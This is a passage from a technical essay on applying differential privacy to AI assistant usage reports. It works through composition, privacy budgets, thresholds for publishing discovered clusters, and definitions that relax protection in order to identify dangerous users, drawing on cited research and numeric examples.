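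A δ of 10^−6 may seem large for a service with 100 million users, but lowering it to 10^−9 raises the noise in the third row only from 39 to 47. Reports that name discovered clusters also need some δ for the labels every week, and those amounts add up.

Companies could in principle compute the tightest bound on the total privacy loss from any mixture of releases. Bun and Steinke note that this calculation is #P-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it. That is one reason to track a quantity like ρ, which can be added up across releases.

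### Running totals

Some monitoring questions concern a total that grows over time, such as how many users have ever asked about making a nerve agent. If the company counts each user only in the week they first ask, removing Anna changes just one weekly figure, by 1. By parallel composition, the company can then add noise of scale 1 to each of the 52 figures, and the total privacy loss for the year is ε = 1.

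That is much better than scale 52, but each count includes only people who have not been counted before. If 20 people ask about biological weapons in the first week of January and keep asking all year, the first weekly figure will be about 20 and the rest will be about zero. The company also has to keep a record of everyone it has already counted.

Adding up the noisy weekly figures gives a running total, but their errors accumulate. After T weeks, the error in the total has a standard deviation of √(2T)/ε, which is about 10 after 52 weeks at ε = 1.

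Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Rothblum studied this problem in 2010 under the name continual observation, as did Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song in 2011. Their solution, the binary tree, adds noise to sums over longer stretches as well as to single periods. Over eight weeks, the company computes a noisy figure for each week, for each pair of weeks (1–2, 3–4 and so on), for each half (1–4 and 5–8), and for all eight weeks. The running total after week 7 is the sum of three noisy figures, for weeks 1–4, weeks 5–6 and week 7, rather than the seven that the simple method would add.

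In return, each figure needs more noise. Anna's one contribution now enters one figure at every level of the tree, so with L levels each figure needs Laplace noise of scale L/ε. If a running total is the sum of m figures, its standard deviation is

(L/ε) × √(2m)

A tree for 52 weeks has seven levels and room for 64 weeks. The hardest running totals combine five figures, so at ε = 1 their error is about 22, twice that of the simple method of adding up the weekly counts. A tree for the 8,760 hours of a year has 15 levels, and the hardest total combines 13 figures. Its error is about 76, against 132 for adding up the hourly counts. (Leaving out the top figure, which no running total needs here, reduces the tree's errors to 19 and 71.) The tree is therefore worth using for an hourly dashboard but not for a weekly report.

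These numbers hold only if each user contributes in a single period. If the company counts a user again every week they are active, someone active all year contributes 52 times, and both methods need 52 times as much noise.

### Questions chosen along the way

Basic and advanced composition both let analysts choose their questions as they go. But both theorems assume that the number of questions and the ε of each are fixed before the first answer, which Rogers and colleagues point out is often overlooked. Their example is a program that keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. It might stop after two questions or two million, so nobody can state its ε in advance. A safety analyst who keeps looking until something turns up behaves in much the same way.

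Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget and blocks any query whose answer would take the total privacy loss over it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead gives a running upper limit on the privacy loss.

With basic composition, both are easy to build, because adding up the epsilons actually used gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. The advanced formula isn't safe to use this way. Its δ′ covers the chance that the answers are unusually revealing by one planned stopping point, but an analyst who can stop at any time has many more chances to stop when they are. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that handles this, but its large constants made it impractical. They also proved that odometers must sometimes do slightly worse than the advanced formula.

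Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed the penalty for filters. Their filter lets the analyst continue as long as

½ Σεᵢ² + √(2 ln(1/δ) Σεᵢ²) ≤ ε

where the sums include the next question. This is the tighter form of advanced composition, with the same constants, and it now holds even when the analyst picks each εᵢ after seeing earlier answers. Only the sum of the squares matters, so the number of questions can stay open.

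For example, with a yearly budget of ε = 5 and δ = 10^−6, the squared ε values of all queries can add up to at most 0.77. A year of weekly reports at ε = 0.1 uses 0.52 of that. The rest would allow 25 more queries at ε = 0.1, or a single, more precise query at ε = 0.5 if something alarming appears. Under basic composition, the budget would have run out after the fiftieth weekly report.

When the filter refuses a query, that reveals nothing about anyone, because the refusal depends only on the epsilons, which the analyst chose using answers that were already differentially private. But the filter makes no exception for emergencies, so if a wave of dangerous requests arrives after the budget has run out, the analyst can't run any queries about it.

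### Charging only the users a question touches

Under the rules so far, every query counts toward everyone's privacy loss. If a company asks about 1,000 rare topics in a year, Anna's privacy loss is calculated as though she might have raised all of them, even if she only ever asked for recipes.

*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) tracks each person's privacy loss separately. A count with Gaussian noise of variance σ² adds ρ = 1/(2σ²) to a person's privacy loss if it includes them and nothing if it doesn't. If a query would take someone over their limit, the system leaves their data out of that answer. In one example that fits monitoring well, a platform counts the users who take part in various activities and chooses which activities to count based on what it saw on previous days.

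At a yearly ε of 1 with δ = 10^−6, ordinary concentrated accounting for 1,000 counts requires noise with a standard deviation of about 170. If the company instead counts each user at most ten times a year, the standard deviation only needs to be about 17, however many questions it asks, and it doesn't have to choose them in advance.

The privacy guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, but Feldman and Zrnic promise accurate answers only for the users who still have budget left. The results therefore describe the whole population only if nearly everyone stays within the limit. In monitoring for misuse, the people who run out first are those who keep doing what the analyst is counting. If the 20 users ask about biological weapons every week and the company counts them each time, all 20 drop out after the tenth week. The count before noise is added then falls from 20 to zero, and an analyst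 could wrongly conclude that the users had stopped asking.

Publishing how much budget each user has left, or passing the balances to another team, can reveal private information, because a balance depends on what the person did. If the company asks how many users mentioned a certain illness and Anna's balance drops, anyone who can see the balance knows that she was one of them. Feldman and Zrnic point out more generally that a small individual loss is not a privacy guarantee in itself, because its size depends on the sensitive data.

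The company can safely publish the limit, which is the same for everyone. It can also show Anna her own remaining budget without exposing other users, since that depends only on her data and on answers already released. But the number of users who have used up their budgets depends on private conversations, so to publish it the company would have to add noise and count the release against the budget.

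### Taking a fresh sample each week

Companies often analyse a random sample because reading every conversation is expensive. Sampling also lowers the privacy cost. If each user has a probability p of entering the sample and the analysis of the sample is (ε, δ)-differentially private, Steinke shows that the guarantee for the whole population improves to

ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1))  and  δ′ = pδ

With a 1% sample and ε = 1, ε′ is about 0.017, so the total privacy loss over a year of fresh weekly samples is less than 0.9 by basic composition.

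The extra protection from sampling relies on the observer not knowing who was in the sample. Once the observer learns that Anna's data was drawn, her protection for that week goes back to ε = 1. Over a year, a user is drawn about 0.5 times on average, and 59% of users are never drawn. But among 100 million users, about 1.5 million are drawn three or more times. Sampling lowers the expected privacy loss per user but doesn't remove the worst case, because one person could still be drawn in all 52 weeks.

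The company also has to sample users rather than individual conversations. If it samples 1% of conversations and Anna has 40 in a week, there is a 33% chance that at least one of hers is included.

Sampling isn't a good way to save privacy budget on a simple count. Scaling a 1% sample up to the whole population multiplies its noise by 100. Counting everyone at the equivalent ε of 0.017 would give noise of scale 59, with no sampling error. Sampling makes sense when analysing everything is too expensive, and the lower privacy loss is then an added benefit.

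### Renewing the budget

Any fixed budget eventually runs out, and an assistant may operate for decades. The usual remedy is to renew the budget every day, week or month. Apple sets daily limits when it collects statistics from its devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which each new upload has its own limit on reuse.

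Renewing the privacy budget each period limits privacy loss only if each period's budget applies to that period's data alone. If the company can use April's budget to query January's conversations again, the privacy loss for people who used the assistant in January has no limit. A review of the whole first quarter has to fit within what is left of the budgets for January, February and March.

With ε = 1 per month, Anna has good protection for something she did only in March, such as asking once about divorce lawyers. If she asks about her illness every month, the yearly total is ε = 12, enough to raise a suspicion from 0.1% to 99.4%. A daily budget of ε = 1 adds up to ε = 365 over a year.

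The best argument for renewing the budget is that a company with a lifetime budget must either stop monitoring at some point, perhaps just before a new kind of misuse appears, or add so much noise from the start that it never sees anything small. The yearly totals also assume a person who contributes in every period and an observer who knows everyone else's data. Someone who uses the assistant twice a year loses privacy only in the periods when they use it.

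Steinke, however, considers combining many pieces of information the greatest risk to privacy. Renewing the privacy budget each period sets no fixed limit on that risk for anyone whose secret lasts longer than one period.

Renewing the budget each period is reasonable if the company sets each period's budget with the yearly total in mind and publishes both figures. At ε = 0.1 per week, the yearly total is about 4 with δ = 10^−6. Ignoring δ, someone who began with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion about Anna could be at most 5.4% sure after reading a year of reports. But a weekly count at ε = 0.1 has Laplace noise of scale 10 and a 95% margin of ±30, so the company couldn't reliably tell a group of 20 from nobody in any one week.

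## Theory: the smallest cluster a private report can show

The smallest group that a differentially private report can show depends on whether the company named the topic before looking at the data. A category fixed in advance always has a noisy count in the report, so the reader only has to tell that count from noise. For a cluster discovered in the data, the company also has to decide whether to print the name. The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe offers closed-set counts for fixed categories and open-set counts for discovered clusters.

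### A threshold for names found in the data

The standard method for publishing discovered names comes from web search. In 2006 AOL published search logs with numbers in place of usernames, and within days a reporter identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her queries. *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2009) showed how a company could publish search queries with a differential privacy guarantee. The company counts how often people made each query, adds Laplace noise to each count, and publishes only the queries whose noisy count passes a threshold. In a usage report, the short label a model gives each conversation replaces the query.

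Suppose for now that each user belongs to only one cluster. If Anna's cluster would exist without her, noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect her. The threshold is there for a cluster that contains only Anna, because its name can't appear unless her data is included. The noisy count of that cluster is 1 plus a Laplace draw, and it exceeds a threshold T with probability ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

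T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the threshold is 14.1. A single report with this privacy budget would almost always show the cluster of 20 users who sought help with a biological weapon. It would leave the cluster out only if the noise were below −5.9, which happens in about one report in 700.

That δ is high for a service with 100 million users. Korolova and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of users, though they call it very paranoid to assume that every query is sensitive. At δ = 10^−8, the threshold rises to 18.7 and the 20-user cluster appears in 86% of reports, compared with 18% at δ = 10^−9.

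The company can print the noisy count beside the name. Counts that have just passed a threshold tend to be too high, so Korolova and colleagues draw fresh noise for the printed figure, which uses some extra ε.

In a test on a week of logs from a major search engine, with ε = 2.3 and δ = 10^−5, the method kept at most 0.75% of the distinct queries. Those queries made up 10% to 35% of all searches, depending on how many queries per user the method counted. The method discards nearly all rare queries, which are most of what people search for.

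### The limit on any method

Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, worked out how much a cleverer rule could improve on this threshold. Let p_k be the probability that the report prints a cluster's name when the cluster has k users. If the name comes only from the data, p_0 is zero. Adding one user can raise the probability only as far as the definition of differential privacy allows:

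p_k ≤ e^ε × p_(k−1) + δ

So p_1 is at most δ, p_2 is at most δ(1 + e^ε), and p_3 is at most δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε)). Adding up the series for k users gives

p_k ≤ δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This is the formula for how δ grows for a group of k people. It applies to any method of choosing names, including having a language model choose them, as long as a name can't appear when nobody has raised its topic.

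For larger clusters, a second constraint becomes the tighter one. The probability of leaving the name out can't fall too quickly as users join, because a missing name would then reveal that someone was absent. Desfontaines and colleagues propose a rule that publishes the name with the highest probability that satisfies both constraints at every size, and they prove that no other rule does better when each user has one cluster. The table compares this rule with the Laplace threshold at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6.

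| Users in the cluster | Chance of appearing, best possible rule | Chance of appearing, Laplace threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 14 | 70% | 44% |
| 16 | 96% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Even under the best rule, five people planning an attack together would appear in about one report in 12,000. No algorithm can improve on that without a larger ε or δ, or a weaker protected unit. The same rule always prints the name of a cluster with 28 or more users.

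With δ = 0 the limit is zero for every k, so the report couldn't name a discovered cluster even if 20 million people were in it. The only way around this is to let the report name topics that nobody has raised. A company could add noise to the count of every possible name, including those with no users, and print the names whose noisy counts are high. Desfontaines and colleagues expect this to fail for long strings, because the number of false names grows in proportion to the number of possible ones. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^40 possible ten-word titles. To average one false title per report at ε = 1, the company would need a threshold of about 91 users.

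Urania, the Google Research design by Liu and colleagues, allows a few false descriptions in a more controlled way. It writes descriptions from a limited set of keywords, and if an empty cluster passes the size test by chance, the system gives it random keywords from that set. A published description can therefore match no conversation, so a description that mentions weapons wouldn't prove that anyone had asked about them.

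### Users who belong to several clusters

Most people use an assistant for more than one thing. If each user can count towards five clusters, removing Anna can change five counts and remove up to five names. The simplest solution is to divide both ε and δ by five for each cluster, which changes the threshold to

T = 1 + 5 × ln(5/(2δ)) / ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the threshold is about 75 users. The noise scale is also five times as large, and the 20-user cluster appears in about one report in 110,000. The formula in Korolova and colleagues gives 79 because it also allows for a user who raises the same topic five times.

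The company could go back to counting one topic per user, but it would have to choose which one. If each of the 20 users has five topics and the company picks one at random, only about four users will still count towards the weapons cluster. A cluster of four has at most a 0.003% chance of appearing. The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe can set its cap on groups per upload from the data, at a private estimate of the 83rd percentile. Most uploads then keep all their topics, but those above the cap lose some.

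Gaussian noise works better when each user can be in several clusters, and Desfontaines and colleagues recommend it for four or more. In the version they prefer, the squares of each user's weights add up to at most 1, so a user in only one cluster adds 1 to it, and a user in five adds 0.45 to each. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) uses a threshold formula for comparison. Under that formula, a cluster needs a total weight of about 23, which takes 24 users who are in no other cluster or 52 users who are each in five.

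Harrison and Manurangsi also prove that, for some settings of the privacy parameters, no single rule is best for every dataset when users can have several topics. They designed a replacement for the Gaussian step that determines only whether to print a name, without producing a count. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, it released 13% to 24% more words from six collections of text.

Such tests count every name equally. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) likewise defines the task as releasing as many items as possible. A method can do well on this measure by finding more topics like hobbies, without finding any more dangerous ones.

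### A year of weekly reports

All these thresholds are for a single report. If ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6 have to last for 52 weekly reports, basic composition allows each report 1/52 of both. With one cluster per user, the threshold becomes

T = 1 + 52 × ln(52/(2 × 10^−6)) ≈ 889 users

With this budget, even the best possible rule shows the 20-user cluster in fewer than one report in two million. Under that rule, a cluster needs about 683 users to have a 50% chance of appearing, compared with 889 under the Laplace threshold.

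At the same ε and δ for the year, Gaussian noise with tighter accounting greatly reduces the threshold, to about 180 users, but that is still nine times the size of the group.

### Fixed categories and false alarms

Privacy doesn't require a minimum count for a fixed category, so the report can print a noisy count of 3 just as it can print one of 3,000. But a safety team that acts on the counts needs an alarm level to decide which ones to take seriously, and noise will sometimes push an empty category above that level.

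Suppose the company watches 1,000 categories every week and is willing to accept one false alarm a year. That is 52,000 counts, so the noise on each may exceed the alarm level with a probability of only 1 in 52,000. If m is the number of counts in a year and F is the acceptable number of false alarms, the alarm level is

A = ln(m/(2F)) / ε

At ε = 1 for each week, the level is about 10 users. A group of 10 sets off the alarm a little under half the time, a group of 13 does so 97% of the time, and the group of 20 almost always does. If ε = 1 covers the whole year, the level rises to about 529 users, and the group of 20 is only 1.47 times as likely to set off the alarm as an empty category.

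These levels assume that each user counts towards one category a week. If each user counts towards five, the noise and the alarm level are both five times as high.

At ε = 1 a week, the alarm level of 10 is a little below the threshold of 14 for discovered clusters. The threshold comes from δ and protects someone whose conversation is the only one in a cluster. The alarm level limits how many false alarms the safety team has to check, so the team can lower it whenever it is willing to check more.

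Desfontaines and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. Their noise has a fixed maximum of 14 at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. The count for a discovered name must exceed this maximum to be published, but the analyst can choose any threshold for categories named in advance. A published count of 15 or more proves that at least one person asked. A lower count could be noise, but an analyst who wants to miss as little as possible can still investigate it.

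### Steps that hide the cluster before any noise

In practice, sampling may leave out the 20 users before the privacy step begins. A random sample of 250,000 of the 500 million weekly conversations, a quarter of the size considered earlier, would contain on average only 0.05 of the group's 100 conversations. To include 14 of the 20 users on average, the company would have to sample more than 100 million conversations.

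Cost is the main obstacle to reading every conversation, but it may be smaller than it seems. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio in 2024, running it on all 500 million conversations would cost about $244,000 a week.

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* presents a Google system that sorts transcripts from a voice recorder app, with user-level ε = 1 for discovering labels. Her slides give an encounter with aliens as an example of a transcript topic that the system withholds under its threshold. A batch holds up to about 100,000 inputs. If each input came from a different user and a topic were as rare as the biological weapon requests, only about one batch in 50 would contain it.

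Clustering can also hide a small group. Liu and colleagues set the number of clusters in their non-private baseline so that the average cluster held about 150 conversations. For 500 million conversations, the same average would require more than three million clusters. With 10,000 clusters, the average would be 50,000 conversations, and the hundred dangerous ones could be placed in a cluster about microbiology homework. Labels that are too specific can instead split the group. If a model labels the 20 users' conversations in three different ways, with at most seven users under each label, no label has more than a 0.06% chance of appearing at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6.

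Editorial choices can remove even more. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made images with Google's Gemini. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. If 2.1 million conversations were sampled from the example's 500 million a week, a topic would need about 12,000 conversations a week to reach 50 in the sample. They also left out conversations that fitted none of their five categories, and kept only the recreational clusters that matched trends already reported in the press, on social media or in blog posts. These choices make sense for a study of viral trends, but any of them could have removed a new kind of misuse.

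Other reports show only the most common topics. Razeghi's proposed system selects a fixed number of concepts with the highest totals, so a danger on its list can go unmentioned because topics such as cooking and homework are more common.

Classifiers also make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly marks one in a million harmless conversations as being about biological weapons, it adds about 500 conversations a week to the 100 real ones. The published count would be six times the true number, and removing the privacy noise wouldn't correct it.

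### Rare shares and small counts

Whether noise can hide a topic depends on how many users raise it, not on its share of use. A topic raised by 0.1% of 100 million users is often called rare, but it involves 100,000 people. Laplace noise of scale 1 rarely changes that count by more than a few users. Even at ε = 1/52, the 95% margin is 156 users, less than 0.2% of that count.

For a topic raised by 0.1% of users, sampling error adds far more uncertainty than differential privacy does. A sample of 250,000 users would include about 250 who raised it, give or take 31.

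Although the yearly budget raises the threshold to 889 users, a weekly report can still show any topic raised by more than about 0.001% of users. That includes many serious problems, some of which companies describe as extremely rare. The 20 people in the example are 0.00002% of users, far below that level.

The same threshold of 14 people is much harder to reach in a small population. At a business customer with 1,000 employees, it is 1.4% of the workforce. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports a similar problem in languages with few users, where an earlier method for finding new words typed on Google's phone keyboard often failed, even at ε = 10 per device per day. That method added noise on each phone, which reduces accuracy more than adding it once to the total. The method that replaced it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

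### Ways to see smaller groups, and what they cost

A company that wants to stay within ε = 1 for the year can publish less often. The table shows the effect on discovered clusters, with δ = 10^−6 for the year, and on the alarm level for 1,000 fixed categories with one false alarm a year. All figures use Laplace noise and basic composition and assume that each user counts once per report.

| Reports a year | Threshold for discovered clusters | Alarm level for fixed categories |
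|---|---|---|
| 52 | 889 | 529 |
| 12 | 188 | 104 |
| 4 | 59 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 |

A longer window helps more when new people keep joining the group. If 20 new people ask each week, a quarterly report covers 260 of them and will show the cluster. If the same 20 people ask every week, only the yearly report will show it.

A longer window also doesn't reveal a larger share of all topics. When Korolova and colleagues compared search logs covering periods from a day to a year, the percentage of distinct queries they could publish hardly changed, presumably because longer logs also contain more rare queries.

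Asking fewer questions lowers the alarm level only slowly, because the level grows with the logarithm of the number of categories. Cutting the categories from 1,000 to 10 lowers the weekly alarm level from 529 users to 289. A company that asked only one question each week and accepted one false alarm a year would still need an alarm level of 169 users.

A short list of named dangers also helps when users have many topics, because topics that aren't on the list, such as recipes and homework, don't use up anyone's contribution bound. The company can count each user once and rarely has to discard anything relevant.

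A short list and a longer window are together enough to find the group of 20. With 10 named dangers, four reports a year and ε = 1 for the whole year, the alarm level is 12 users. The group sets off the alarm in 93% of the quarters in which it is active, with one false alarm a year and no need for δ. But the company learns of the group up to three months late, and only if someone had put the danger on the list.

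The list has to come from outside the protected conversations. Razeghi allows public sources or a separate dataset, and requires a private mechanism with its own privacy loss for any label taken from the protected records. *SHIP* (2026) combines private discovery with names supplied by a model to keep finer detail. If the model generates a name without access to the conversations, the company can treat it as a fixed category, and only the count needs protection. A list made this way could be much longer than one written by a committee, but each addition raises the alarm level slightly, and the model may omit categories that its makers also failed to think of.

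The remaining option is to use a larger ε for some categories. Suppose the company reports weekly, gives 10 dangerous categories ε = 0.4 a week, and keeps every other category at 1/52. The alarm level for the dangerous categories is then about 14 users, and the group of 20 sets it off in 96% of weeks. A user who appears in one of these categories every week has a yearly ε of 20.8 under basic composition, and the company must quote that figure as its guarantee for everyone because it can't say who is in those categories. Someone who only asks for recipes still has a privacy loss of at most 1. A novelist or vaccine researcher whose questions fall into a dangerous category gets the weaker protection, even though an observer's mistaken suspicion could harm them most.

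## Theory: protecting ordinary users while searching for dangerous ones

A usage report can count the 20 users who sought help with a biological weapon without revealing who they are. A safety team needs names to close their accounts or call the police, but ordinary differential privacy doesn't let a company identify them accurately. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves a limit on the accuracy of any yes-or-no answer that depends on whether one person's record is in the data. At ε = 1, the answer must be wrong at least 27% of the time in at least one of two cases, when the record is there or when it isn't.

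A company could try to avoid false accusations by naming people very rarely. Suppose it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of naming any given innocent user, which means about 100 false accusations among 100 million users. Changing a user's conversations from innocent to dangerous can multiply the chance of naming that user by at most e², so the company would have at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance of naming each of the 20 dangerous users.

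*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and counts the unusual records rather than identifying them. Other researchers have given up protecting everyone equally. They keep the inequality that defines differential privacy but apply it to fewer pairs of datasets, so that it no longer covers the people they want to find. Their examples are terrorists in phone records, people moving around a building, and credit card fraud. None of them discusses conversations with AI systems, so we can only argue about what their definitions would mean for the 20 users.

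### Searching a network for targets

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into a protected group and a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. Each person's private data are their contacts. Whether someone is a target is fixed, and the searcher can learn it only through a costly investigation, such as surveillance or a medical test.

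Two networks G and G′ are neighbours only if they have the same targets and differ in the contacts of a single protected person. A search algorithm A satisfies protected differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

The definition does not limit what the output reveals about who is a target or about contacts between targets. A complete list of the targets is the same for all neighbouring networks, so it can be published without any privacy loss under the definition.

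How the searcher finds targets can still expose someone else. In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, you have a rare, stigmatized disease and have discussed it with your uncle, a specialist, and with your small-town doctor. If the police arrest both for fraud related to the disease, your neighbours may guess that you are the link between them and therefore have the disease.

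The algorithm hides such links by adding noise when it moves from one group of targets to another:

1. It starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, beginning with those who have the closest ties to the targets found so far. Whenever it confirms a new target, it adds that person's contacts to the queue. It stops when every remaining contact of the group turns out to be protected.
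2. To find another group, it gives everyone not yet investigated a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share. It adds Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each score, where Δ is the most that one protected person's contacts can change a target's score.
3. It investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a target, and then returns to step 1 from there.
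4. It outputs the confirmed targets and leaves out everyone it investigated and cleared.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a search that finds k separate groups satisfies protected differential privacy with a total of (k − 1)ε. This total doesn't depend on the number of targets in each group. Step 1 needs no noise because it always ends with the whole connected group of targets, whichever protected people the algorithm investigated along the way.

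They tested the algorithm on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and on a larger network of scientific co-authors. Neither network had real targets, so they created artificial ones with a random process that spread along the links. They used noise of scale 20, which makes the privacy loss 0.05 for each new group, and ran the private search 200 times for each arrangement of targets.

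When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as a search without noise, and the factor e^ε levelled off at about 1.17. The gap between the two searches was wider when there were several medium-sized groups. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches mostly investigated innocent people and found few targets. The factor stayed below 2 in all three cases.

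The result for the 20 users depends on whether they are connected. If they share a payment card or work in the same laboratory, and the company treats such ties as contacts, it could start from one of them and find the rest with a privacy loss of zero. If they are strangers, the formula gives a loss of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which is still modest, but the search would be useless because the scores wouldn't point towards any of them.

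An AI company also uses the conversations it is supposed to protect to judge who is dangerous. Kearns and colleagues left open how to protect people when private data determine who counts as a target.

### Protecting only sensitive records

Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, start with a policy, a rule that marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive. Replacing one sensitive record with any other record produces a neighbouring dataset. This relation is one-way because a non-sensitive record can replace a sensitive one, but not the reverse. The usual differential privacy inequality then has to hold only in that direction.

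Publishing every non-sensitive record would break this rule. Suppose a building's tracking system treats the smokers' lounge as the only sensitive location and shows where everyone else is. If Bob is missing from the display, he must be in the lounge. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack. To prevent it, they release each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and never release a sensitive one. A sensitive record is always missing, while a non-sensitive record is missing with probability e^(−ε), so the two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, the method releases about 63% of the non-sensitive records.

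To apply this to an assistant, a company could write a policy that marks requests for help with weapons as non-sensitive and everything else as sensitive. "Non-sensitive" here means only that the requests lose protection. The table treats everything a user did in a week as one record. It compares the chance that at least one of a group's records appears with the chance that an ordinary private report names the group's cluster, at ε = 1.

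| Users in the group | Ordinary differential privacy, best possible rule, δ = 10^−6 | One-sided, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 99.995% |
| 20 | 99.9% | above 99.9999% |

The company could then cluster the released records and name the clusters with no further privacy loss. It could discover a kind of weapon that nobody had listed, as long as the policy was broad enough to cover it. But the released records would also contain everything else those users typed that week, perhaps including questions about an illness. Treating each conversation as a separate record avoids this, but then the guarantee for everyone else also covers only single conversations.

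If the company needs only a count, it can use one-sided noise, which only lowers the count of non-sensitive records. The noise has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ε. It can't cause a false alarm, because any published figure above zero proves that the policy marked at least one user. With a yearly budget of ε = 1 spread over 52 weeks, the 20 users would produce a figure above zero in about 32% of the weeks in which they were active. With ordinary noise and the same budget, the alarm level for 1,000 fixed categories was 529 users.

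Doudalis and colleagues prove that releases made under different policies together protect only the records that every policy marks as sensitive. If a company's safety team exempts requests about weapons and its fraud team exempts requests about scams, only users who made neither kind of request keep the guarantee across both reports.

A released record can also expose someone whose own record is protected. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a non-sensitive room that people can reach only through sensitive ones, so seeing someone there reveals that they have just been in a sensitive room. Similarly, a released conversation about weapons might mention a colleague's illness.

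### Treating unusual records as anomalies

A fixed policy requires deciding in advance which records lose protection. Asif and colleagues want to find records that are unusual compared with the rest of the data, such as a strange card payment. Whether a record is unusual depends on other people's records, so publishing a list of the protected records would leak information.

Asif and colleagues call a record an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within distance r of it, and normal otherwise. A record is sensitive if it is normal, or if adding or removing at most k records could make it normal. Under this definition of an anomaly, a record is sensitive when at least β + 1 − k records, including itself, lie within distance r of it. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one record and that record is sensitive in at least one of them. They call the resulting guarantee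 sensitive privacy.

Their algorithm answers whether a given record is an anomaly. If B records lie nearby and the record isn't sensitive, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

e^(−ε(β + 1 − k − B))

so the most isolated records are the easiest to identify. On a set of 284,807 card transactions with ε = 0.1, the average error for randomly chosen test records was about 10^−21, compared with 47.5% for the best algorithm under ordinary differential privacy. The method worked less well on small datasets. With 3,772 thyroid patients, the error was 8.7%.

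For an assistant, the distance could be measured between the vectors that represent users' conversations. If the 20 users' vectors lie close together and far from everyone else's, the group loses full protection when β is at least 20 + k. With β = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm would misjudge a member of the group less than 0.1% of the time.

The same settings would take full protection away from any other isolated group of up to 90 users, including the 50 patients with the rare illness. If the weapons group grew to 200 people, its members would regain full protection. Asif and colleagues say their definition solves the problem that Kearns and colleagues left open. It does if the goal is to find rare records, but a safety team is looking for danger, and most rare conversations aren't dangerous. Anomalies typically keep some protection, but the more unusual a record is, the less it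 keeps, which is bad for people with rare illnesses.

### Who may lose protection

None of these definitions limits who the targets can be. One-sided differential privacy allows a policy that marks criticism of the government as non-sensitive, just as it allows one that marks requests for nerve agents that way. Kearns and colleagues also assume that investigations are always accurate, whereas an AI company would have to rely on a classifier, reviewers or both.

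If each false alarm came from a different user, about 500 innocent people a week would lose protection along with the 20 real targets, at the classifier error rate assumed earlier. Innocent people would make up 96% of those flagged. Under the one-sided method at ε = 1, the company would release the records of about 316 of the 500 innocent people.

These mistakes would mostly affect people whose questions resemble an attacker's, such as biosecurity researchers and novelists. A larger ε for dangerous categories would weaken their privacy guarantee, but a policy that marks their records as non-sensitive removes it entirely, when exposure could lead to job loss or a police search.

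One reply is that an investigation would examine the researcher anyway, because someone has to read the conversation to find out whether it is innocent. Differential privacy never covered what a company's own staff can see. Kearns and colleagues call this examination intrusion and treat it as a separate loss of privacy, and their algorithm's output omits everyone it clears. A company could likewise review flagged users before removing anyone's protection. If reviewers cleared 99% of the 500 innocent users and confirmed all 20 real targets, the final list would have 25 users, five of them innocent.

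That is a good reply, but it does not help those five people. It also holds only if nobody notices the investigation. Kearns and colleagues exclude investigations that involve interviewing someone's family or coworkers, because being chosen for one can itself reveal private data. Suspending a researcher's account during a review could have the same effect if coworkers notice.

Accepting intrusion also makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. Kearns and colleagues point out that a searcher who investigates everyone achieves perfect protected privacy, with ε = 0, because the search never uses anyone's contacts. They set this option aside because it would cost too much and because background checks on a whole population may be indefensible. Cost is much less of an obstacle for an AI company, since a model can read the conversations. That leaves intrusion as the main objection, and ε doesn't measure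 it.

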